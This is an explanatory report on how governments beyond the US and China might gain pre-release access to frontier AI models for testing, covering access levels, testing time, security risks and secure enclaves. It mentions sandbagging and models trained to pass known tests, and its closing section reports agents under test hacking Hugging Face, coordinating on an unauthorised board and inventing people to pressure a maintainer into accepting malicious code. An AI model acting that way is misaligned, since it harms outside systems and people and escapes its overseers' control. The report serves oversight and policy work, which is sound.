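# How governments outside the United States and China could gain access to frontier AI models before release

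## Who builds frontier models and why other governments want to test them before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. A single general-purpose model can write software, translate, summarise medical papers and search a computer network for weak points, whereas earlier AI systems each did one job. A model stops being a frontier model as better ones appear, so lawmakers who need a fixed definition can use the amount of computation that goes into training. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both train general-purpose models, but outside estimates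 put both below the threshold. By this measure, nearly all frontier development takes place in the United States and China.

### From training to release

Development begins with training, in which a program adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model predicts text and other data well. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, work through problems and use tools. A developer can repeat this further training on the same base model, as the Chinese company Moonshot did to turn its July 2026 model, Kimi K3, into the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro in October (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026).

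Next, the company's staff test what the model can do and add safeguards. They may train it to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and set rules for banning users. The company then releases the model in either closed or open-weight form. Customers using a closed model send requests to the developer's servers and never hold the weights. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights, run them privately and alter them. Some developers give a limited group access before any wider release. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its ability to find security flaws, and gave it to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations.

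Developers can use a model internally, for research and for writing code, well before they release it, and outsiders do not see when that use starts. Testing is also risky. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 two frontier developers and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each described AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. AISI alone counted nineteen such events in ten runs. A government that gets access only at release, or even a week before, may therefore miss part of the risk.

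### The American lead and its size

At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest models that the public can use, followed by Meta and Amazon. The top three all keep the weights of their best models closed. The leading Chinese developers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi, publish the weights of many of their best models.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models on 3 December by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, a level that an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true gap may be larger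 because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Estimates of the gap are longer in cyber security, the field that currently worries governments most. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months. The two groups used different tests and models, so the later figure does not mean that the gap has widened. On either estimate, hacking abilities now found only in American companies' safeguarded models could be available to anyone, without those safeguards, by the summer of 2027.

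### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do and how it behaves. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* (Kore and Dhawan) lists the usual kinds: automated sets of tasks, red-teaming (experts try to provoke harmful output), studies comparing how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model, and tests of agents (models that act over many steps with little or no human help).

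A recent example of the last kind comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model must break into without human help. Unlike earlier AISI ranges, it has no weak path for the model to find, and its security controls are stronger. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours, and its median cost was $168.

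AISI ran that test with the model's cyber safeguards off, so the result shows what the model can do but reveals little about what an ordinary customer could get from it. AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched the model within days, and AISI published the result on 1 December. The British government had the finding before the launch, while governments without an arrangement of their own could read it only about two weeks after the launch.

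### Reasons to test before release, and the case for waiting

The most practical reason for wanting results early is to allow time for repairs. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, the operators of hospitals, banks and power grids need to fix that software before attackers have the same tool. Fixes are slow to reach users even after they have been written. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

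A test result can only warn a government, which needs to use the model itself to find the holes in its own systems. Few governments could use Mythos. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that AISI received access and the European Union was offered it after talks, while most of the world had none. The think tank worries that most governments and central banks could come to depend on American firms for their cyber security.

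Governments also want tests that are independent of the developer. A developer that has spent heavily on a model and faces rivals has a motive to find it safe enough to sell. Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister at the time, said in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* that companies should not be left to "mark their own homework". An outside test can be useful even when it confirms the company's assessment. The outside result on Zero Energy was consistent with that of OpenAI, which had already placed GPT-6.2 Astra in its "Critical" category for cyber capability.

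Governments also want a say in the safeguards while they are still easy to change. Before release, the developer can retrain the model to refuse more requests, limit who gets access first, or postpone the launch. Schwab and colleagues add that training fixes a model's capabilities and that every product built on the model inherits them, so a regulator who reviews one product at a time may never examine the model as a whole. Timing matters most for open-weight models, because once the weights are published, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

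Testing a model after release can still be useful. The developer of a closed model keeps control of it after launch and, as AISI points out, can watch for misuse, repair safeguards, cut off users and withdraw the model. It can therefore still fix a fault that a government finds in the second week. Defenders also have the months before an open-weight model catches up, and they lose little of that time if testing begins a week after launch instead of a week before.

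Early test results also become outdated quickly. The Decoder reported that in April 2026 Mythos Preview completed an AISI range called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second range that no earlier model had completed.

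Developers also complain about the number of possible testers. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected in 2024 that companies could not satisfy a separate set of demands in every jurisdiction. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues describe in detail, doubts that outside governments can constrain frontier developers at all. He thinks these governments would do better to regulate how people and firms use the models.

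These objections are strong for a closed model whose safeguards hold. They are much weaker for open weights, and they depend on nothing going wrong in the first days after a launch. A government that tests the public version also has to get past the safeguards, and may never learn what the model can do without them. AISI could measure GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability only because it had a version with the safeguards off. An outside government therefore needs a special arrangement with the developer whether it tests before or after release. Once it has one, testing early takes little extra effort and leaves more choices open, and the government can still test again later.

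### How the demand began

The first public promise came on 12 June 2023, when Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The speech did not specify a date, the depth of access or a penalty for breaking the promise, and "priority" access need not mean access before release. Sunak also announced a summit and £100 million for an expert taskforce.

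That summit met at Bletchley Park, north of London, on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, ten countries and the European Union joined ten companies in a session on testing. Neither the Chinese government nor any Chinese company took part. The session produced the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which supports tests before and after deployment. Under it, governments are to ensure that outsiders evaluate "frontier AI models developed within their countries". Other countries where a model will be on sale may receive the results if sharing "can be done safely, securely and appropriately". Those countries remain responsible for protecting their citizens, but the text gives them no right to run a test.

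Accounts of what the companies promised at Bletchley went further than the chair's statement, which does not oblige any company to hand over a model. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says seven leading developers committed to pre-deployment testing at the new British institute. The government's statement to the UK Parliament also welcomed commitments to allow such testing. By the following year, a committee of MPs was complaining that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models before release, and it wanted the next government to name those that had refused, as Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*. Current agreements between developers and governments are more specific but also voluntary.

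### What a safety institute is

The AI Safety Institute, which grew out of Sunak's taskforce and opened at the summit, was meant to do the British testing. The United States had announced its own institute a day earlier, inside its standards agency, NIST. Japan followed in early 2024. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

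A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, researches how to test them, and exchanges findings with companies and other governments. Most are not regulators. techUK (2024), a British industry association, described the UK institute's results as early warnings of potential harm rather than a stamp of "safe" or "unsafe", and noted that the developer still decides whether to release the model. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, including the European Union, almost every evaluation body lacks the power to act on its findings.

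An institute can still examine a model from a country that has no agreement with it. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July 2026, about a week before the date Moonshot had announced for releasing the weights. When a developer unveils a model before publishing its weights, testers have a short period in which a warning could still make a difference. Moonshot voluntarily left twelve days between the two steps for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

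### Whose consent matters

Access before release depends on three parties. The first is the developer. Because it holds the weights, it decides who sees the model, when, and with which safeguards on, unless a law requires otherwise.

A developer's home government, meaning the government of the country where it has its headquarters, can direct it by law or by pressure. That government can forbid the company to share a model abroad or ask to see the model first, as the United States did in June 2026 with an order requesting 30 days of voluntary testing. The location of the headquarters matters more here than where the researchers work. Google DeepMind works from London, but its parent company is based in California, so its home government is that of the United States.

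The last party is the outside government, meaning any government other than those of the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues say it must govern models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". Its consent also matters, because access comes with terms it may not like, such as keeping its findings secret. It also has reason to keep its tests secret from developers. AISI keeps details of its methods confidential so that nobody can prepare a model for the test, and showing a developer the questions in return for access would remove much of the test's value.

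## What access to an unreleased model consists of

A developer that promises a government access to a model may let government staff send it questions for a week, or let them retrain it and study its internal calculations for a month. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts such arrangements by how far into the model a tester can reach, what the developer discloses about it, and how long the test lasts. Governments outside the United States and China also have to consider when their turn to test comes, because even a thorough test cannot change a launch that has already happened.

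### How far into the model a tester can reach

With black-box access, the tester sends inputs and reads outputs. This can include much more than the public gets. Charnock and colleagues count as black-box access a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse harmful requests, earlier versions saved during training, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, and the option to turn off input and output filters. With these, a government can find out whether a model can do something dangerous when nothing stops it. The written reasoning helps distinguish a refusal from a lack of ability. Black-box access is enough for a test like the one AISI ran on GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards off.

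Black-box testing cannot establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and the result depends on how skilfully they design the tasks. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (inputs that get round the safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input).

Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access and gives the tester a limited view of the inside of the model. The tester may see the probability that the model assigned to each word or piece of a word. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who can only read outputs needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who can have the model score that answer can calculate its probability in one pass by multiplying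 the probabilities of its words, though only for that exact wording.

Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which means training the model further on data that the tester chooses. Testers can then see what the model could do if someone else fine-tuned it. This matters most when the developer plans to publish the weights or sell fine-tuning as a service, since users could then fine-tune the model themselves.

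White-box access lets testers read and change the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. They can also use gradients, which show how a small change to any internal number would alter the output. These tools help them look for sandbagging, where a model scores lower on a test than it could, and for abilities that no prompt has brought out. Most of the evidence that testers find more with white-box methods comes from open models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

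A developer can grant white-box access without handing over the weights by letting testers work on its premises or through an interface to its servers. A government that holds its own copy of the weights can also repeat a test a year later and keep its questions hidden from the developer, but this arrangement has the most serious consequences if a copy leaks.

Even the deepest access to a model will not answer some questions about the company, such as whether staff already use the model internally or who can overrule a decision to delay release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should also see governance records and interview staff. They grade audits on four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they consider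 the top two levels unfeasible for now.

### Information and time

Charnock and colleagues divide the information a developer can disclose into four kinds: the training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the developer's own test results, and the safeguards. Each can be disclosed in varying detail. For test results, the least detailed disclosure is a yes-or-no assurance, such as the one OpenAI once gave METR, an American evaluation group, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. A more detailed disclosure describes the methods and sample sizes, and the most detailed includes complete reports and transcripts. With transcripts, a government can judge whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test. If it also knows how much dual-use material went into the training data, it has a better idea of where to look for dangerous capabilities.

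Testers get anywhere from no time with a model before release to more than 20 working days. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to sign, treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Testers have often had much less. In 2025, for example, AISI and the evaluation group Apollo Research had under a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

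Testers who have three weeks or less can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues. They usually lack time to design new tests, build the software that lets a model act as an agent, or rerun a test that broke. If the window is long, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version different from the one they tested.

More of one dimension of access only partly makes up for less of another. Testers who can see the model's word probabilities need fewer attempts to reach a firm result, which helps when time is short. But a backdoor is hard to find without access to the model's internals, even for a tester who has the full training data, and extensive documentation is of little use to a team with four days to read it.

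Charnock and colleagues also combine the dimensions into three access levels, which they match to the Code's standards for "appropriate" access. They describe the first level as involving "minimal time", yet list at least 20 working days under it, the same as for the second. A government's access agreement therefore needs to state depth, information and time separately rather than rely on a level's number.

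### Place in the queue

If two governments each get 20 days with the same model and the same depth of access, the one that goes first may be the only one able to influence the launch. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the American executive order of June 2026 as setting up a "preview before the preview". The US government would see certain models before every other trusted partner, and a classified threshold would determine which models. An outside government that negotiates a good test may still have to wait until after the US government and a group of American companies have had their turns.

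RUSI also warns against treating early access as a mark of status. Tests before release often use harmless stand-ins for the real task, and their results depend on the tools that testers give the model. A government that runs a poor test early may learn less than one that waits for the results of a good test run by someone else.

### Five days compared with four weeks

A government might want to know whether an unreleased model can break into a company network without human help. Suppose the developer offers five days of black-box access with the safeguards off. If each attempt takes 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest range, testers running one attempt at a time could complete seven.

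If any of the seven attempts succeeds, the government knows that the ability exists and can start warning the operators of important systems. Seven failures are much less conclusive, because a model that succeeds 35% of the time would still fail seven times in a row in about one case in twenty (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). At the usual 95% confidence level, they rule out only success rates above about 35%. Four weeks of continuous running would allow 43 attempts, and if all of them failed, the government could rule out success rates above about 7%.

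Running several copies at once would close most of that gap. AISI must have overlapped its attempts to fit 12 into four days in November. The extra weeks are more useful for the work people do between attempts. In the first week, testers might read the transcripts and notice that the model kept stalling because one of its tools returned an error. In the second, they might repair the tool and run everything again.

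With deeper access, testers can fine-tune the model on worked solutions to similar problems. If its success rate jumps, the model needed little training to show the ability, and anyone able to fine-tune the released model could bring it out. The testers can also see how the safety filters score each request, look for requests the filters miss, and check the developer's fixes before launch.

Four weeks of failures would still not prove the model safe. Someone may build better tools for it next month, and Brundage and colleagues note that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Five days of access can be enough to raise an alarm, but a government that wants to endorse a developer's claim that a model falls below some danger threshold needs something closer to four weeks.

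### Testing a model, using it and hearing about it

Evaluation access is for studying what a model can do and how it behaves. Use access is for putting the model to work, such as searching a government's own software for flaws. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the two separately. The Commission wants an EU evaluation capacity, planned for 2027, to assess models' risks and developers' measures against them. It also wants a testing platform by the end of 2026, where public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure can see how well a model performs security work. Participants must bring their own access keys and pay their own costs, so they need use access before they join. The Commission notes that the two kinds of testing require different skills and resources.

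The same login might serve both purposes, but evaluators and users need different terms. An evaluator wants the safeguards off, freedom to provoke failures and, ideally, the right to publish. A user wants enough capacity to scan a large body of code, and continued service when the next version comes out. The Commission is also drafting a blueprint for giving users access. It will include criteria for which European organisations should get access and a plan for what to do if a company or a foreign government withdraws it, but will place no new duties on developers.

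In a briefing, the developer tells officials what it has found. They can ask questions, but they cannot test the model themselves, and the developer chooses what to show. A government that receives another tester's results gets an independent view, but it has no say in which questions the tests address. The results of a four-week test may still be more useful than five days of its own testing.

### Who got what in 2026

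Project Glasswing, the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview that began publicly on 7 April, let its members use the model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), partners such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, with up to $100 million in free usage. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that the project was adding about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. In October Anthropic moved members into a wider three-tier programme that security teams can apply to join.

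Whether this was pre-deployment access depends on what counts as a release. Anthropic did not plan to put Mythos Preview on general sale, so every partner had it ahead of the public. But the partners were effectively customers, since they were using it for real work, many of them for several weeks before the announcement, and were to pay by volume once the free usage ran out. In the strict sense, only someone who examined the model before the partners started using it had pre-deployment access. Chatham House reported that the US government and AISI also had the model. AISI published its evaluation in April, after the partners had started work, but the publication date does not show who had the model first.

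OpenAI's offer to EU bodies was for use access, and it came after release. The company began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May, about two weeks after it released GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). On 11 May it offered the cyber model to European businesses, governments, cybersecurity authorities and EU bodies, including the Commission's AI Office (Quartz, 2026). George Osborne, who runs the company's work with governments, told IAPP that the aim was to ensure Europe's institutions and utilities were "properly defended". The Commission wanted something closer to supervision, and said access would let it "follow deployment of the model very closely".

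Anthropic took longer, offering ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a place in Glasswing after a meeting with the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that the EU first had to set up a secure way of handling the model. On 12 June an American export order interrupted access to the newest version, Mythos 5.

Reports conflict on when ENISA first gained access to Mythos. In July Euronews (2026) wrote that ENISA already had restricted access. On 10 September a Commission spokesman announced that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was "now testing it", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Euronews may have been referring to the older Preview or counting the offer as access. Either way, ENISA got Mythos 5 about three months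 after Anthropic's selected partners did, and Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported that it still had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1.

OpenAI was much quicker to give ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra, but still did so only after release. It released the model on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

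ENISA was trying out Mythos 5 as a tool for finding vulnerabilities, which by the Commission's own distinction is closer to a trial for use than to an evaluation of risk. The Next Web presents the tests as an early example of the EU's AI Act at work. That seems to overstate the Act's role, given the purpose of the tests and the fact that the Act's supervisory powers over these models belong to the Commission. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has disclosed which configuration ENISA received, so outsiders cannot tell how much a risk evaluation could have found.

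Reuters reported on 18 May that Anthropic planned to brief the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules for the G20 economies, on the weaknesses Mythos Preview had found in the financial system. The board's chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, had requested the briefing. The reports do not confirm that it took place. FStech's *Anthropic to brief financial watchdog on AI cyber risks* notes that the board's members include China, so a briefing could reach governments that Anthropic would be unlikely to trust with the model. A central bank might learn from a briefing what kind of flaw to look for, but it would need other tools to find it.

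### Open weights and Chinese models

Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model more deeply than any developer of a closed model is known to have allowed. A government can read the model's activations, fine-tune it and keep its questions secret, without a deadline or anyone's permission. It does not get the training data or the developer's internal results, because the weights do not contain them. It also gets the model no earlier than everyone else, on the day of release.

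Open models can substitute for some kinds of use access. The Commission advises European organisations to start using them now to find vulnerabilities. RUSI expects American restrictions to push more countries towards open models, and notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. But defenders who depend on open models get each new ability months late and on the same day as the attackers who download them, so they have no head start on repairs.

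Open-weight models are a poor substitute for evaluation access to a closed model, since a test of Kimi reveals little about the next Claude. But a safety institute's staff can use them to learn white-box methods, so that they are ready if the developer of a closed model ever agrees to white-box testing.

China's rules give its regulators an earlier look at models than foreigners get. The interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 require companies offering services to the public that could sway opinion to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with Chinese regulators. A foreign government that wanted to examine a Chinese model before launch would need a separate agreement with the developer or with Beijing.

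Without one, its best opportunity is to test a model after the developer unveils it but before the developer publishes the weights, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. This testing happens after launch, so it is not strictly pre-deployment access. Testers who rely on the public service during this period have only black-box access with the safeguards on, and the developer can shorten or eliminate the period whenever it likes.

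## What access puts at risk and how it can be protected

When a developer lets an outsider test an unreleased model, more people could steal, leak or misuse it. The tester also takes a risk, because the developer may learn the test questions. Several of the usual protections reduce one side's risk by increasing the other's.

### What developers and their home governments fear

Theft of the weights would be the worst loss. *Position* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) puts the cost of training a leading model at tens of millions of dollars. A thief would get the model for free and could remove its safeguards. The home government has more reason to care about who the thief is than about the company's money, because a foreign state or a criminal group could gain abilities that the developer had kept from the public.

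A tester can also leak trade secrets even if the weights stay secure. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival that learned a developer's methods could save a great deal of computing power. Training data is also sensitive because it may contain users' private information or material that exposes the company to copyright claims.

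A tester's findings can be dangerous. A report showing that a model can carry out a certain kind of attack, and which safeguards failed, would help an attacker until the developer fixed the problem. Keeping the model on the developer's own servers does not remove this risk, because the tester writes the report.

Attackers also target the organizations that test models. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

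A model can leak without an attacker. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Meta was sharing the model widely for research, with few controls, so the leak is weak evidence about the risk of a supervised government test.

### What testers fear

Test questions often end up in a model's training data, even by accident, and a high score may then reflect memory instead of ability. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models.

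A developer could also cheat. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who knew the test questions could train a model to hide an ability, or to behave safely only on those questions. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the company's cars detected the official emissions test and changed how the emission controls worked. They point out that an AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is under way and controls the model throughout.

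Governments have another reason to keep their tests secret. State testers can build national-security information into their tests, which AISI considers an advantage, but a leaked set of questions about biological weapons could reveal what a government knows about those weapons.

Testers usually reach a closed model through an interface on the developer's servers, where the developer could record everything. Some developers promise certain customers not to keep any data, but a tester may have no way to verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, therefore ran only a "semi-private" set of questions on OpenAI's o3 and held back their fully private set. A tester who wants better terms has little bargaining power, since the developer can refuse the test.

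Bucknall and colleagues define a privacy problem as a case where the evaluator needs to know something the model's owner wants to keep private, or the owner needs to know something the evaluator wants to keep private. If both are true, they call it a mutual privacy problem.

In white-box testing, for example, the evaluator needs to see the model's internals, which the owner wants to hide. The owner needs to know that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits and handling the model securely. The easiest way to check is to watch the evaluator work, but this reveals the evaluator's questions to the owner.

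### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

Some kinds of access are riskier than others. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rated the risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI's Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce with support from Google. The taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025. The project drew on 39 experts, including people from frontier developers, and specialists reviewed drafts early in 2026.

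The resulting matrix rates how much each of eight kinds of access contributes to each risk. A "high" rating means the access is a primary route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. "Medium" means the access helps meaningfully, and "low" means its contribution is indirect or limited. The ratings do not estimate how likely a leak is. The table below leaves out the low ratings.

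| What the tester can reach | High | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers to questions | Bypassing safeguards | Theft, misuse, stolen logins, access that outlasts its purpose |
| The model's internals, to read | Theft, accidental exposure | Reconstruction by a rival, bypassing safeguards, misuse, stolen logins |
| The model's internals, to change | Tampering, bypassing safeguards, misuse, access that outlasts its purpose | Theft, accidental exposure, stolen logins |
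| Settings and standing instructions | None | Bypassing safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen logins, access that outlasts its purpose |
| Training data | Reconstruction by a rival, accidental exposure | Tampering, misuse, stolen logins |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | Reconstruction by a rival, bypassing safeguards, stolen logins |
| Connected tools | Access that outlasts its purpose | Bypassing safeguards |
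| Servers and hardware | Stolen logins, access that outlasts its purpose | Theft, tampering, misuse, accidental exposure |

Hurel and colleagues consider access that lets testers change a model's internals the riskiest kind. Fine-tuning falls into this category even though it counts as grey-box access, so the depth of a tester's access is an imperfect guide to its risk. A developer can reduce the risk of tampering by letting testers fine-tune a separate copy and deleting it afterwards.

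They judge that access to a model's answers and access to its test results carry the least risk overall. But they rate the risk of theft through access to answers as medium, because someone who collects enough answers can train an imitation of the model. They also rate the risk of accidentally exposing test results as high, which matters to any government that plans to share its findings with allies.

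Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. They looked only at evaluation companies and independent researchers, leaving out government regulators. A safety institute may have better vetting and more secure buildings than a start-up, but it may also attract more determined spies. The matrix is a reasonable checklist for a government negotiating access, but a developer cannot use it to determine how risky that particular government is.

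### Ordinary protections and their costs

Some protections take little effort. Logins can expire automatically when a test ends, which addresses a risk rated high in three of the eight rows. Hurel and colleagues also recommend hardware security keys and duties to report breaches and to destroy data afterwards. They assign the technical measures to developers and most of the others to developers and testers jointly.

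Testing on the developer's premises or servers protects the model's weights but gives the tester less privacy. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing testers' sessions to prevent theft, but those logs would contain the test questions. A government could bring only questions it is willing to let the developer see, as the makers of ARC-AGI did, though it would then never run its most sensitive tests.

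Vetting staff lowers the risk that a tester will steal or sell something, but it doesn't prevent honest mistakes. It also takes time and shrinks the pool of people who can do the work, whom small institutes already struggle to find. The developer's home government may not accept another country's clearances.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that sees both the model and the tests and tells each side only what it needs to know. This needs no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, both sides would have to trust the same body, and a leak from it could expose the secrets of both.

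### Secure enclaves and double-blind tests

A secure enclave can do part of the intermediary's job with hardware. It is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, and the chip uses keys to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running.

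In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, one party rents such a machine from a cloud company, and both check the fingerprint against the software they agreed to use. The developer then uploads the model and the tester uploads the questions. Once both approve the code, the machine runs the test and releases the result to whichever party they chose.

Each side's code may also contain secrets, but each side needs to know that the other's code will not leak anything. Trask and colleagues let the parties hide parts of their code, provided that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data outside the enclave.

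The earliest trial involved AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), they used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions, so neither side risked exposing real secrets. The test took under two hours after setup. Anthropic could see the evaluation code, and Bucknall and colleagues add that the testers could see the model's architecture.

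In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported a pilot in which both sides had real secrets. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on one Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. One set of questions came from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety test by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these questions, which covered subjects including weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Staff at AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI developers, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. Singapore's safety institute used the same method with its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

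Trask and colleagues report that the method worked but give no test scores. They put the computing overhead at under 5%, citing an Nvidia estimate. The main obstacle was the human work of legal agreements and code review.

The pilot still required trust in Google. An enclave protects its users only if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer do not conspire against them, and here the cloud company was also the model's developer. Google's services signed and verified the report that was supposed to show what the machine was running. AVERI also had to accept some proprietary Google code that it could neither inspect nor check against the approved list. An independent cloud company and verifier would make a future test more convincing.

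The model was also small and had been public since 2025. Frontier models need many linked machines, and Trask and colleagues have not yet extended the method to them. A list of prepared questions is much easier to protect than an agent that works for hours with outside tools. For now, enclaves look usable for secret question sets but unproven for the cyber tests that concern governments most.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes hardware that would reveal only the final result to each side. That would protect secrets better, but testers, unlike AVERI's staff, would have no transcripts of the model's answers to study.

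Some people object to any secrecy about tests because outsiders cannot spot a bad test they never see. Bucknall and colleagues find this objection compelling and suggest accrediting testers and reserving the strictest secrecy for national-security questions. Developers can also help testers if they know the testers' methods. After an early audit by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped it find more if they had known its approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give testers more information about the model, even if the testers then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows.

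### When a model under test attacks real systems

Hiding the model and the questions does not stop the model from causing harm during the test. Three organisations disclosed such cases in 2026: OpenAI on 21 July, Anthropic on 30 July and AISI on 4 August, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's chronology. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's case, agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and coordinated the work on an unauthorised message board. Anthropic attributed its three incidents to a misconfigured test environment run by an outside party. OpenAI also reported that Irregular, a company that tests its models, had notified it of an incident on 29 July.

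AISI's *Incident Report* gives the most detail about a government tester. AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, 122 times in all, to compare the ranges. It counted nineteen unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took seventeen of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

The nineteen actions were closely connected, and most came from one agent's sustained effort to solve its task. In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

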